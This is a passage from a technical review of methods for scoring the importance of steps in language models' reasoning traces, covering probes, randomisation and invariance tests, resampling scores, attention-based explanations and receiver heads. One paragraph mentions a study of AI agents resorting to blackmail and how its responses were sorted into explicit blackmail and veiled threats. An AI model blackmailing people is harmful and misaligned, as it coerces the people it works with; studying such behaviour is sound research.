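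They also fed the traces to a randomly initialised model and trained a probe on its activations. This probe did worse than the others but still better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues had already noted that random networks represent their input in non-trivial ways, and a random transformer's activations can retain much of the information about which words a step contains. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on a random model, because only the excess is evidence about what the model learned in training.

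A further control used surface features of the text: a step's position and length, its counts of numbers and operators, its similarity to the question and to earlier steps, and stock phrases such as "wait" or "recall that". A linear regression on all of them beat chance but did substantially worse than the probe. That comparison is a little unfair because the probe isn't linear, but a classifier of the same type as the probe, using counts of words and short phrases, also did worse. Probes on activations for the step alone, without the preceding trace, did worse too and got only 57 to 73% on HARP. In some cases, wording is a poor guide to a step's importance. "Let's compute vectors." was an important step in one trace, while "Let's analyze region." was removable in another.

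Gemini, asked to classify single steps, was right at most 60% of the time, even when it saw the full trace. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the text alone is probably not enough to classify a step. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Their prompt told Gemini to call a step removable if the later sentences would still be logically supported without it, but the labels depended on whether the model still got the answer without the step. Gemini also had no training examples. A small text-only model, ModernBERT, did better after training on the labels, but still worse than the probe.

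The controls are fairly good evidence that the probes detect something beyond wording and position. The exact accuracies may be slightly too high, because Nikankin and colleagues divided the labelled steps into training and evaluation sets, apparently without keeping steps from the same trace in the same set, and report the best evaluation result over 30 rounds of training.

They also gave one model's traces to a different trained model and used the second model's activations to predict the first model's labels. Accuracy was as high as before, which they take as a sign that importance is a fairly universal concept. The result also means that the probe's score depends on having a trained model but hardly on which one. This makes the probe somewhat more like a well-informed reader of the text, which is a limitation for someone who wants to know whether a particular model relied on a particular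 step.

Probes for other step scores need the same controls. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 workshop paper, predicts resampling importance from activations and concludes in its abstract that resampling importance reflects genuine properties of the model's computation rather than measurement artefacts. The abstract mentions no control with a random model, shuffled labels or surface features. Without such controls, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe could also succeed by detecting the kinds of sentence that tend to score highly.

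In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measure the probability of the answer at the end of each step and find that it often jumps to a stable, high value in a single step. Their probes predict from a step's activations whether it comes before or after this jump. The probes also work on types of task that were not in the training data, so they are unlikely to rely on the vocabulary of one subject. They might still rely on phrases that occur in every subject, such as those that introduce a result.

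### Randomisation tests still to run

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) offers some guidance on how to randomise a language model, although it studies a different interpretability tool, sparse autoencoders. These break a model's activations down into features that people can hopefully interpret. Researchers often grade the features by having a language model describe each one and then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, features from random and trained transformers got similar grades.

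Heap and colleagues made random models by redrawing every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. In one version they also redrew the vectors that represent the tokens, and in another they kept the trained ones. They also used the models as they were before training. On the standard measures, the redrawn models were more similar to the trained models than the untrained ones were, possibly because their weights were the right size. A test of step scores should therefore use random weights of the same size as the trained ones, or the scores may change only because of the scale. Keeping the trained token vectors makes the test stricter, because the random model then still has some information about what the words mean.

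The most direct test would feed a fixed trace to the randomised model, score the steps by attention and by gradient, and compute the rank correlation of these scores with the original scores and with the steps' length and position. The randomised model's gradient ranking could also guide Nikankin and colleagues' search. If the cores were as small as those found with the trained model's gradients, the trained weights would be contributing nothing to the ranking. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

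A version of this test with less risk of confounding would adapt Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures. The prompt would contain two problems and ask for the answer to only one, but the trace would work through both. The steps for the other problem should score low with the trained model. A score that depends mainly on length, position or mathematical vocabulary would be about the same for both sets of steps. This test, too, seems to be new for step scores.

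There also appears to be no equivalent yet of training on shuffled labels. One could randomly reassign the answers to a set of problems and fine-tune a copy of the model until it gives these wrong answers from the question alone. One would then feed it the original traces and check that it still gives the memorised answers. If it does, the steps no longer determine the answer, and any score meant to measure their influence on it should fall to nearly zero.

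## Input invariance: scores that change when behaviour does not

A randomisation test changes the model and checks that the scores change with it. The reverse test makes a change that leaves the model's behaviour alone and checks that the scores stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) calls this requirement input invariance and shows that adding a constant to the data is enough to make several saliency methods violate it.

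### A shift that the network cancels

A single neuron computes $wx + b$, with weight $w = 2$ and bias $b = 0$, so it outputs 6 for the input $x = 3$. Suppose someone now stores the data with 10 added to every input, so the 3 becomes 13. Lowering the bias to $-20$ cancels the change exactly, because $2 \times 13 - 20 = 6$.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 3 | 13 |
| Bias $b$ | 0 | −20 |
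| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, reference point 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, reference point = smallest input (0, then 10) | 6 | 6 |

The gradient is the same in both cases, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 26 because it includes the 20 that the shift adds to the output but not the 20 that the bias subtracts.

The same trick works for a deep network. If a constant $m$ is added to every image, changing the first layer's biases from $b$ to $b - w^{T}m$ gives every later layer the same numbers as before. Kindermans and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network for handwritten digits (MNIST). The original pixels ran from 0 to 1, and the shifted ones from −1 to 0. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient maps were identical, and so were their maps from guided backpropagation, which had barely changed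 when weights were randomized in the previous section's experiments. The maps from gradient times input differed.

Implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients, doesn't rule this out. It applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input, and these two don't, because the second neuron outputs −14 when given the unshifted 3.

Kindermans and colleagues also used the shift to plant a picture in the heatmap. They chose a digit $x$ and a hand-drawn cat $\hat{s}$, and solved for the constant that makes gradient times input return the cat:

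$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x .$$

Limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction kept the digits visible. The network classified them as before, but the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients showed a cat.

### What the reference point decides

Integrated gradients measures each feature against a reference point, so its result depends on whether that point shifts with the data. With a reference point of zero, the method fails in the same way as gradient times input. It passes with a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, because adding a uniform constant to the data shifts that value by the same amount. But this version also failed when they added a checkered pattern instead. The shift then differed from pixel to pixel while the reference image remained uniform, so the checks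 appeared in the heatmap.

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that none of this is an error in the method. Zero is black in the original digits but the brightest value after the shift, so the same row of zeros now stands for a white image. How a digit differs from a black image and how it differs from a white one are different questions, so their answers need not match. In the neuron above, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 before the shift and −20 after it, so 6 and 26 both correctly measure how far the output is from the output at the reference point. If the analyst moves the reference point with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, the attributions stay the same for any constant shift, including the checkered pattern and the cat.

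This reply seems right for integrated gradients, and it means the analyst has to choose and defend a reference point. Kindermans and colleagues write that a reasonable choice "will naturally depend upon domain and task". The reply is less help to users of gradient times input, because that method in effect sets the reference point to zero. Normalising the data first, for example by subtracting the average image, would remove a constant shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it won't deal with every other transformation. They were also worried about language and audio. Misleading scores over words may look reasonable, whereas a cat in the explanation of a digit is easy to recognise as an error.

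Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe a related weakness. They changed the pixels of 512 correctly classified photographs by amounts too small to notice, and the predicted labels stayed the same. Even when the changes were random, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average, for all three methods they tried. Deliberate changes could move the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it. They point out that the methods aren't broken, because the network's slopes do differ between the two images and the maps correctly show this. An unchanged label therefore does not show that a network's behaviour is unchanged, which also matters when the input is a trace.

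### The equivalent for reasoning traces

Scoring the steps of a chain of thought doesn't involve adding a constant to the input, but it does require choices that play no part in the model's ordinary run. The analyst has to decide where each step ends, which phrase makes the model answer early, which final answers count as the same, and how similar two sentences must be to count as saying the same thing. The model and its trace stay the same whatever the analyst decides, so any change in the scores comes from those decisions.

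Choosing what to compare a step with is slightly different, because it sets the reference point. If forced answers, leave-one-out and rollouts give different scores, that may only be because they measure different things, as with the black and the white image. A difference that comes from moving a similarity cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75 is harder to defend, since hardly anyone would have a reason to prefer one cut-off to the other.

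### Forced answers and rollouts favour different sentences

The clearest evidence that the reference point matters comes from Bogdan and Macar, who calculated both forced-answer and rollout scores for the same traces. They had a language model sort the sentences into eight types, such as recalling a fact, planning, computing, and expressing uncertainty (including going back on an earlier step). Computations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. For the forced answers, they cut the trace after each sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening bracket for the answer, and sampled 100 completions. They used KL divergence to measure how the answers changed from one sentence to the next, as they did for rollouts.

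Computations had the highest average importance under forced answering. Under counterfactual importance, plans and expressions of uncertainty scored highest, while computations and recalled facts scored lower. The pattern for counterfactual importance was similar on a second, smaller model. The first section's invented example shows the same reversal. The evidence comes from only ten mathematics problems, which Bogdan and Macar chose because the main model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. On problems that the model nearly always solves, a plan could not change the outcome as much.

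"Computations matter most" and "plans matter most" can therefore both be true of one trace, and neither claim means much without the reference point. Bogdan and Macar can at least give reasons for preferring rollouts, which would not be possible for an arbitrary setting.

The wording of the early-answer phrase is closer to an arbitrary setting. A phrase that ends in an opening bracket leaves the model no room to work further before answering. A looser phrase, such as "So the answer is", might let it write out a short calculation first, and a plan would then get more of the credit. Bogdan and Macar don't report results for other phrases.

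Du and colleagues scored steps by advantage and found yet another order. In a small model with its thinking mode off, self-checks and expressions of uncertainty were the types most often consequential in correct responses, while statements of the final answer were in incorrect ones. Bogdan and Macar, by contrast, found that statements of the final answer had the lowest counterfactual importance of all eight types. The difference can't be attributed to the score alone, because the two studies also used different models and problems and divided their traces differently. Bogdan and Macar also left out everything after the point at which more than 98% of rollouts agreed, which is where most final answers would be.

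Agreement between two methods can also come from a shared reference point. In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) applied two attribution methods to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved primary-school word problems in English, French, German, Chinese and Bengali. The first method, ContextCite, deletes different combinations of steps (32 per response in this study) and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses each step's coefficient as its score. The second method sums the gradient over the words of each step.

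Both methods gave the most weight to the last step before the answer. ContextCite did so in all five languages, and its importance scores rose along the trace whether the answer was correct or incorrect. When the answer was wrong, the rise was steeper in English, German and Bengali but slightly less steep in French and Chinese. The Bengali figures probably mean little, because the model averaged 1.04 steps per response and got only 3.6% of the problems right. The gradient results come from just eight problems in each of three languages.

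Ferrao and colleagues take the weight on the last step as a reason to doubt that the reasoning is faithful. A simpler explanation is that both methods keep the rest of the written trace fixed and measure what the answer depends on, and the last step usually contains the final calculation. Forced answering would probably favour this step for the same reason. A rollout score might give it a score near zero if the earlier steps had already determined what the model would write there. The agreement between the two methods is therefore only weak evidence that the model solved the problem in the last step.

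### Which answers and which replacements count

Movement between wrong answers, which Du and colleagues object to counting, can dominate a KL score. Suppose that half of all rollouts reach the correct answer, 400, both before and after a step. Before the step 40% end at 350 and 10% at 300, and after it these two figures have swapped. The chance of a correct answer hasn't moved, so the step's advantage is zero. The KL divergence is

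$$0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.42 .$$

Another step raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 70% and reduces the shares of both wrong answers proportionally, but its KL divergence is only 0.09. The step that did not change the share of correct answers scores nearly five times as high.

Again, whether this is a fault depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why the model said 350 rather than 300 would care about the first step. But the score also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the first step's score falls to zero and the second step's stays at 0.09. Merging outcomes can lower KL divergence but never raise it, so finer categories tend to make steps look more important. Macar and colleagues, who study blackmail by AI agents, sort responses into six categories and count explicit blackmail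 separately from veiled threats. A sentence that only changes explicit blackmail into a veiled threat therefore gets a score above zero, but it would get zero if the two were one category. Even in mathematics, "0.5" and "1/2" have to count as the same answer, or a sentence that only affects the format will seem to affect the result.

Counterfactual importance has the further difficulty that it may rest on very few rollouts. If 8 of 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original, one rollout more or less moves the estimated probability of an answer by 12.5 percentage points. Having so few rollouts also raises the noise floor, the average score of a step with no effect. For a comparison of $n_1$ rollouts with $n_2$ others over $k$ possible answers, it is roughly

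$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

With two possible answers, and with 100 rollouts on one side and 8 on the other, this is about 0.07, nearly seven times the floor for 100 rollouts on each side.

This affects some types of sentence more than others. Bogdan and Macar found that plans and expressions of uncertainty often had replacements with a different meaning, and that computations had fewer such replacements. The upward bias should therefore be largest for computations. Computations still scored lower than plans, so the bias is unlikely to explain the ranking, though it may well distort the scores of individual sentences.

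The number of usable replacements depends on the similarity cut-off. For the plan in the first section's invented trace, the filter raised the score from 0.70 to about 1.3. If a stricter cut-off keeps only the 20 least similar replacements, and one of those rollouts reaches 400, the score becomes about 1.7. The model, the trace and the rollouts are the same in all three cases.

Macar and colleagues set the cut-off at the median similarity, as Bogdan and Macar did, but used different data and a different model to turn sentences into vectors. A median cut-off is easy to apply to any dataset, but it is relative, so it would still count half of the replacements as different in a dataset where nearly all were close paraphrases. Scores from two such studies are not on the same scale, even when the formula is the same. Reporting the ranking at several cut-offs, with the number of replacements that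 remain at each, would show how much the ranking depends on the cut-off.

In the blackmail scenario, changing the rule for replacements changed the conclusion about which sentences matter. Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence scored about the same. When Macar and colleagues also required the sentence's content to stay out of the rest of the trace, planning sentences stood out. They added this requirement because models often repeat an idea that has been removed, so the stricter rule is a better justified reference point than the ordinary one.

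### Where one step ends and the next begins

Researchers have not agreed on how to divide a trace into steps. *TRACES* (2026) lists four existing approaches: splitting by token or sentence, splitting by paragraph, splitting at special markers or changes in the model's uncertainty, and asking a language model to do it. Nikankin and colleagues split at the ends of both sentences and paragraphs and call this standard procedure, while *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of work splits only at blank lines. The same paper warns that a language model asked to mark the steps may mark them differently each time and may alter the text.

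How reasoning is divided into steps can change a finding. If two sentences each raise the chance of the answer by 0.07, both fall short of Du and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 for a consequential step. Scored as one paragraph, they have an advantage of 0.14 and could pass. The opposite can also happen. If one sentence raises the chance from 50% to 90% and the next brings it back to 50%, both are highly consequential, but a paragraph that contains them has an advantage of zero.

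Few studies test this directly. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that empirical validation of segmentation strategies "remains limited", and tests its own measure under several of them, but that measure is not a step-importance score. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) splits 100 traces into paragraphs and then into sentences. Using sentences raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, but no reasoning type's share moved by more than about 6 percentage points. This is reassuring for anyone who measures the mix of step types, but it doesn't show that the same passages would get the highest importance scores.

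*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a less reassuring example, attempts to reproduce a measure of how a model's uncertainty changes along a trace. The prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the program that divided the text looked for blank lines. A model that followed the instruction exactly could therefore have its whole trace counted as one step. The rule led to exclusion rates between 0% and 14%, depending on the model. The study's plan included an analysis of other ways to divide the text, but it had not been run.

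Such an analysis would take almost no extra computation for resampling importance and advantage. Rollouts sampled at every sentence boundary include those at every paragraph boundary, so an analyst who has them can score whole paragraphs without running the model again. Counterfactual importance would need a little more work, because the analyst would have to compare whole paragraphs with their replacements.

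### Rewording a trace

A paraphrase resembles a constant shift in that it changes the form and keeps the meaning. Unlike a shift, which leaves the network's behaviour exactly as it was, a paraphrase may change it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all of them could solve, and on science and logic problems. At five points in each trace, they had another model rewrite everything so far, then let the original model continue eight times. They compared 100 of the rewritten traces with the originals by hand to check that the content had survived.

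The models usually still reached the right answer, but after the paraphrasing they expressed less doubt, wrote shorter traces and were less accurate. In one example, the paraphrase changed a hesitant "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" to a brisk "To solve this problem, I need to find". The original style apparently helps a model keep checking itself. So an importance score that changes after a paraphrase may correctly reflect a change in the model's behaviour, as the heatmaps did in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment.

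A fair test would first sample rollouts from the original and the reworded trace, and keep only paraphrases that leave the distribution of answers the same at every step. Resampling importance and advantage would pass automatically, apart from noise, because they depend only on those distributions. Counterfactual importance could still change, because its similarity filter depends on the wording. The test would be most useful for scores from attention, gradients and language-model judges, which can change with the wording even when the answers stay the same.

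There seems to be no published test of this kind for reasoning steps. The closest is in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), which scores how much each user turn in a conversation contributed to a model's unsafe behaviour. Paraphrasing each user turn, while keeping the model's replies the same, produced scores with an average rank correlation of only 0.419 with the original ones. The rate at which the method flagged turns in conversations without any annotated evidence hardly changed, from 26.6% to 27.0%. Paraphrasing therefore had little effect on false positives but greatly changed the ranking of the turns, and the ranking is what people usually want from an importance score.

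## Attention weights as explanations

Rollout scores take thousands of extra model runs, whereas a language model already computes attention weights every time it writes a token. The weights also look like importance scores, since they are never negative and always add up to 1. In 2019, three papers on text classifiers tested whether the weights actually measure importance. Researchers who now rank reasoning steps by attention face much the same objections.

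### What an attention weight measures

An attention mechanism combines many vectors into one. Suppose a network has turned the words of a text into vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and given each a relevance score $r_i$. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ and the combined vector $c$ are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i .$$

In a simple text classifier, the prediction depends only on $c$. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, repeats the operation many times. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head uses its own weights to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought Anchors* has 1,920 heads.

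A large weight doesn't always mean a large effect. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the sum than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a later technique that accounts for the vector's length. Earlier parts of the network also mix information from other words into $h_i$, the vector for word $i$. A high weight on the position of "and" may therefore add information that came from "brilliant".

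### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores for the same words, using eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. The attention weights did not correlate strongly with either score, although the gradient and leave-one-out scores correlated well with each other.

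Next, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights among the words, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. Such weights were easy to find for many texts. For a film review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, yet the model's predicted probability that the review was positive stayed above 99%. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

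Part of this result is simple algebra. If a classifier has two classes and a linear output layer, its score is $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score that vector $h_i$ would get on its own. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens. New weights for a review of that length must add up to 1 and keep the score the same. These two equations leave 177 degrees of freedom for changing the heatmap, as long as no weight becomes negative. A task with many possible answers constrains the weights more, and shuffling them did change the predictions much more on questions about CNN news stories.

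### Erasing the words with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker requirement, that the weights identify the vectors that matter to the rest of the classifier, whatever words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 again, and recomputed the prediction. The rescaling kept the combined vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training.

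Erasing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In the models that attended to whole sentences, 84 to 90% of the documents kept the same predicted class whichever vector was erased. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence was spread over the document, so any one of several sentences was enough to classify it.

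They then erased vectors one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few erasures. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order but much worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words), the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight was often slightly better still.

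When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, so that each vector represented a single word, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. With an encoder that read the full text in both directions, the models kept their original decision long after losing most of the vectors. This suggests that the encoder spreads information widely across positions. Every layer of a transformer also mixes information between positions, so attention scores from its later layers may be unreliable measures of importance.

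### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and picked new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

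"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests and runs them on text classifiers like those in "Attention is not Explanation". The simplest test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two sets of news articles, the classifier did almost as well with equal weights. It had little need for learned attention on those datasets, so they could not show whether attention explains a classifier's predictions.

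Another test measures how much the attention weights vary by chance when the same model is trained eight times from different random starting points. They varied surprisingly little for short film reviews (the SST dataset). For patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records, they varied so much that the alternative weights looked less impressive.

The other two tests use a second model. In one, a simple network that processes each word without its context has to use the attention weights of the original classifier. If the weights mark informative words, they should help it. In the other, a new classifier learns to imitate the original's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving its attention away from the original weights $\alpha_b$. Its loss for each text is

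$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss rewards different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this imitator the adversary. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1.

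| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original classifier | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network | from the original classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
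| Simple network | from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the original classifier's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights worked poorly on three of the four. So training makes attention favour informative words. But this test can't show that the original classifier relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe what it measures as independent of the model, whereas a faithful explanation must be about a particular model.

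The adversary is in some ways the strongest evidence against attention. It could shift its attention weights a long way and still score as well as the original model on every dataset, though it could not shift them as far as Jain and Wallace had by treating each text separately. The two trained models behave almost identically but have different attention maps, so attention comes close to violating implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. A defender can reasonably reply that the models may reach the same predictions by different internal routes, in which case their maps should differ, but then nobody can tell from a map alone what would change the prediction.

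### Where the debate settled

Neither side won outright, and their conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation a person wants. Serrano and Smith call it a noisy predictor of importance. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) treats attention weights as a source of plausible explanations only, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a later overview of the debate, in which the answer depends heavily on the task.

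Researchers now tend to take attention to show where information can flow, and to want another test before they treat it as a measure of importance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example in which a language model was told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word and to the words "Do not" was nearly the same whether or not the model obeyed. The forbidden word got 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it used the word anyway, and "Do not" got 0.006 both times.

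### Receiver heads

To score reasoning steps, Bogdan and Macar use only receiver heads, the attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences.

For each head $h$, they average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gives a table $A^h_{jk}$ of the attention that sentence $j$ pays to an earlier sentence $k$. They then average each column of the table:

$$v^h_k = \frac{1}{|J_k|}\sum_{j \in J_k} A^h_{jk},$$

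where $J_k$ is the set of sentences at least four places after $k$. The gap keeps out the attention that sentences pay to their immediate neighbours. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives similar values of $v^h_k$ for every sentence, and a head that concentrates on a few sentences gives a few large ones.

They measure this concentration by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one sentence in a hundred got all of a head's attention, the kurtosis would be about 98. They average each head's kurtosis over the 20 traces and take the 16 heads with the highest averages. They then score each sentence by the average of $v^h_k$ over those heads.

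Some heads are consistently receiver heads across problems. Bogdan and Macar computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. Receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads.

Neither figure shows that the chosen sentences matter. A head that always attended to the opening sentence would be perfectly consistent between the halves. Randomly selected heads agreed with one another at 0.45, so something that affects heads in general must cause much of the agreement.

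One candidate is position, because evenly spread attention favours early text, as in the randomly initialised transformer discussed earlier. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of a sentence's length but not of its position. With even attention in a trace of 4,000 tokens, a sentence near token 400 would still score 2.4 times as high as one near token 3,600. Real heads also favour recent text, which has the opposite effect. Bogdan and Macar describe both effects and see no reason why they should cancel. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position had distorted their findings, so they corrected for it only with the four-sentence gap.

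The receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to computations. This agrees with the rollout scores for plans and expressions of uncertainty, but not for self-checks, whose counterfactual importance was fairly low.

To test whether receiver heads matter to the model, Bogdan and Macar switched some of them off and had it attempt 32 problems, 16 times each. Accuracy was 64.1% with all heads working. Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference. With 512 receiver heads off, accuracy fell to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% when they switched off other heads from the same layers. That difference was statistically significant, but 512 is over a quarter of the model's heads, and the sentence scores come from only 16. The experiment also tests only whether the heads matter, and a head could be essential to the model even if the sentence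 it attends to most is not.

The sentences with the highest scores got 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the reasoning model as in the ordinary language model it was built on, which suggests that reasoning training sharpened those heads. The smaller Llama-based model showed no such difference.

A small follow-up posted on an online forum switched off 20 receiver heads and measured counterfactual importance. Plans became more important and computations less so, while switching off 20 random heads lowered the importance of most kinds of sentence. But the experiment used only one problem and 12 rollouts. If each comparison had 12 rollouts on each side and two possible answers, a sentence with no effect would still score about 0.08 on average, so the result is at most a reason to repeat the experiment with more data.

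### Attention suppression

Bogdan and Macar acknowledge that attention weights are observational and don't establish cause, so they also tried an intervention called attention suppression. It stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, without changing the written trace. For each later token, they compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without suppression, then average the logarithms of these values over each later sentence. This estimates how directly each sentence depends on each earlier one.

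They compared the result with a version of resampling that measures effects on later sentences. For an earlier sentence $S_i$ and a later sentence $S_j$, it is

$$P(\text{a sentence like } S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(\text{a sentence like } S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}),$$

where the replacement has to differ in meaning. In one trace about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39.

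Suppression and resampling had an average rank correlation of 0.20 over the 20 traces, and the correlation was positive in 19 of them. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and Macar expected a higher correlation for these nearby sentences because suppression is meant to measure only direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

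Suppression makes the model continue a text in which it cannot attend to one sentence, even though later sentences refer to it. This situation did not occur in training, so part of the change in the model's predictions may be a reaction to it rather than to the loss of what the sentence said. Bogdan and Macar list this as a limitation. Serrano and Smith had the same concern when they rescaled the remaining weights, but rescaling corrects only the size of the combined vector.

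The method can still suggest which sentences in a trace depend on each other. In the problem about the binary digits of a hexadecimal number, suppressing sentence 12, a plan to check the model's first answer, strongly affected sentence 66, a statement that leading zeros don't count. A link across 54 sentences would be hard to find by reading. But the transcript has 74 sentences, so there are about 2,700 pairs, and anyone who looks at the strongest links will probably find a few that seem to make sense.

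### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

Receiver-head scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison did not include the sentence's effect on the final answer.

However, a correlation of 0.22 is weak for someone who wants to find particular sentences. If we assume for simplicity that both scores follow bell curves, about 18% of the sentences in the top tenth by attention would also be in the top tenth by resampling, compared with 10% if the scores were unrelated. In a trace of 140 sentences, the two top-14 lists would share two or three sentences, rather than the one or two expected by chance.

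Bogdan and Macar call the correlation between suppression and resampling substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and rollouts are noisy. Noise does lower correlations. If a score's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of it, the observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

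If the attention score has no noise and the resampling score has a reliability of 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.22 implies a true correlation of 0.44. But a resampling score that unreliable would be of little use for judging single sentences. If its reliability is high, noise can't explain the weak correlation, and the two methods mostly measure different things. Splitting the 100 rollouts in half and correlating the scores from the two halves would show how reliable the resampling score is, without new model runs.

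Distance between sentences may also account for some of the agreement between suppression and resampling. A sentence usually affects the next one more than it affects a sentence three places later, and both methods should detect this. Their scores could then correlate even if neither method distinguished the more important of two equally distant sentences. It would be better to compute the correlation separately for each distance.

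In 2019, Jain and Wallace treated weak correlations of this kind as evidence against attention. They could do so because gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. In *Thought Anchors*, no two of the three scores agree well. Receiver heads correlate with resampling at 0.22 and with suppression at 0.19, and suppression correlates with resampling at 0.20. Bogdan and Macar use resampling to check suppression, and then take the agreement as support for resampling. Correlations around 0.2 suggest that the scores have something in common, but they are too weak to validate any of the three for individual sentences.

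### Ranking steps by the answer's attention

In 2026, several papers used a simpler score, which measures how much attention the final answer pays to each step. Most of this work aims to make reasoning shorter. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, define the score of step $s_k$ for one attention head as

$$S(s_k) = \frac{1}{|s_k|}\sum_{m \in \text{answer}}\ \sum_{n \in s_k} a_{m \to n},$$

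where $a_{m\to n}$ is the attention from answer token $m$ to reasoning token $n$, and $|s_k|$ is the number of tokens in the step.

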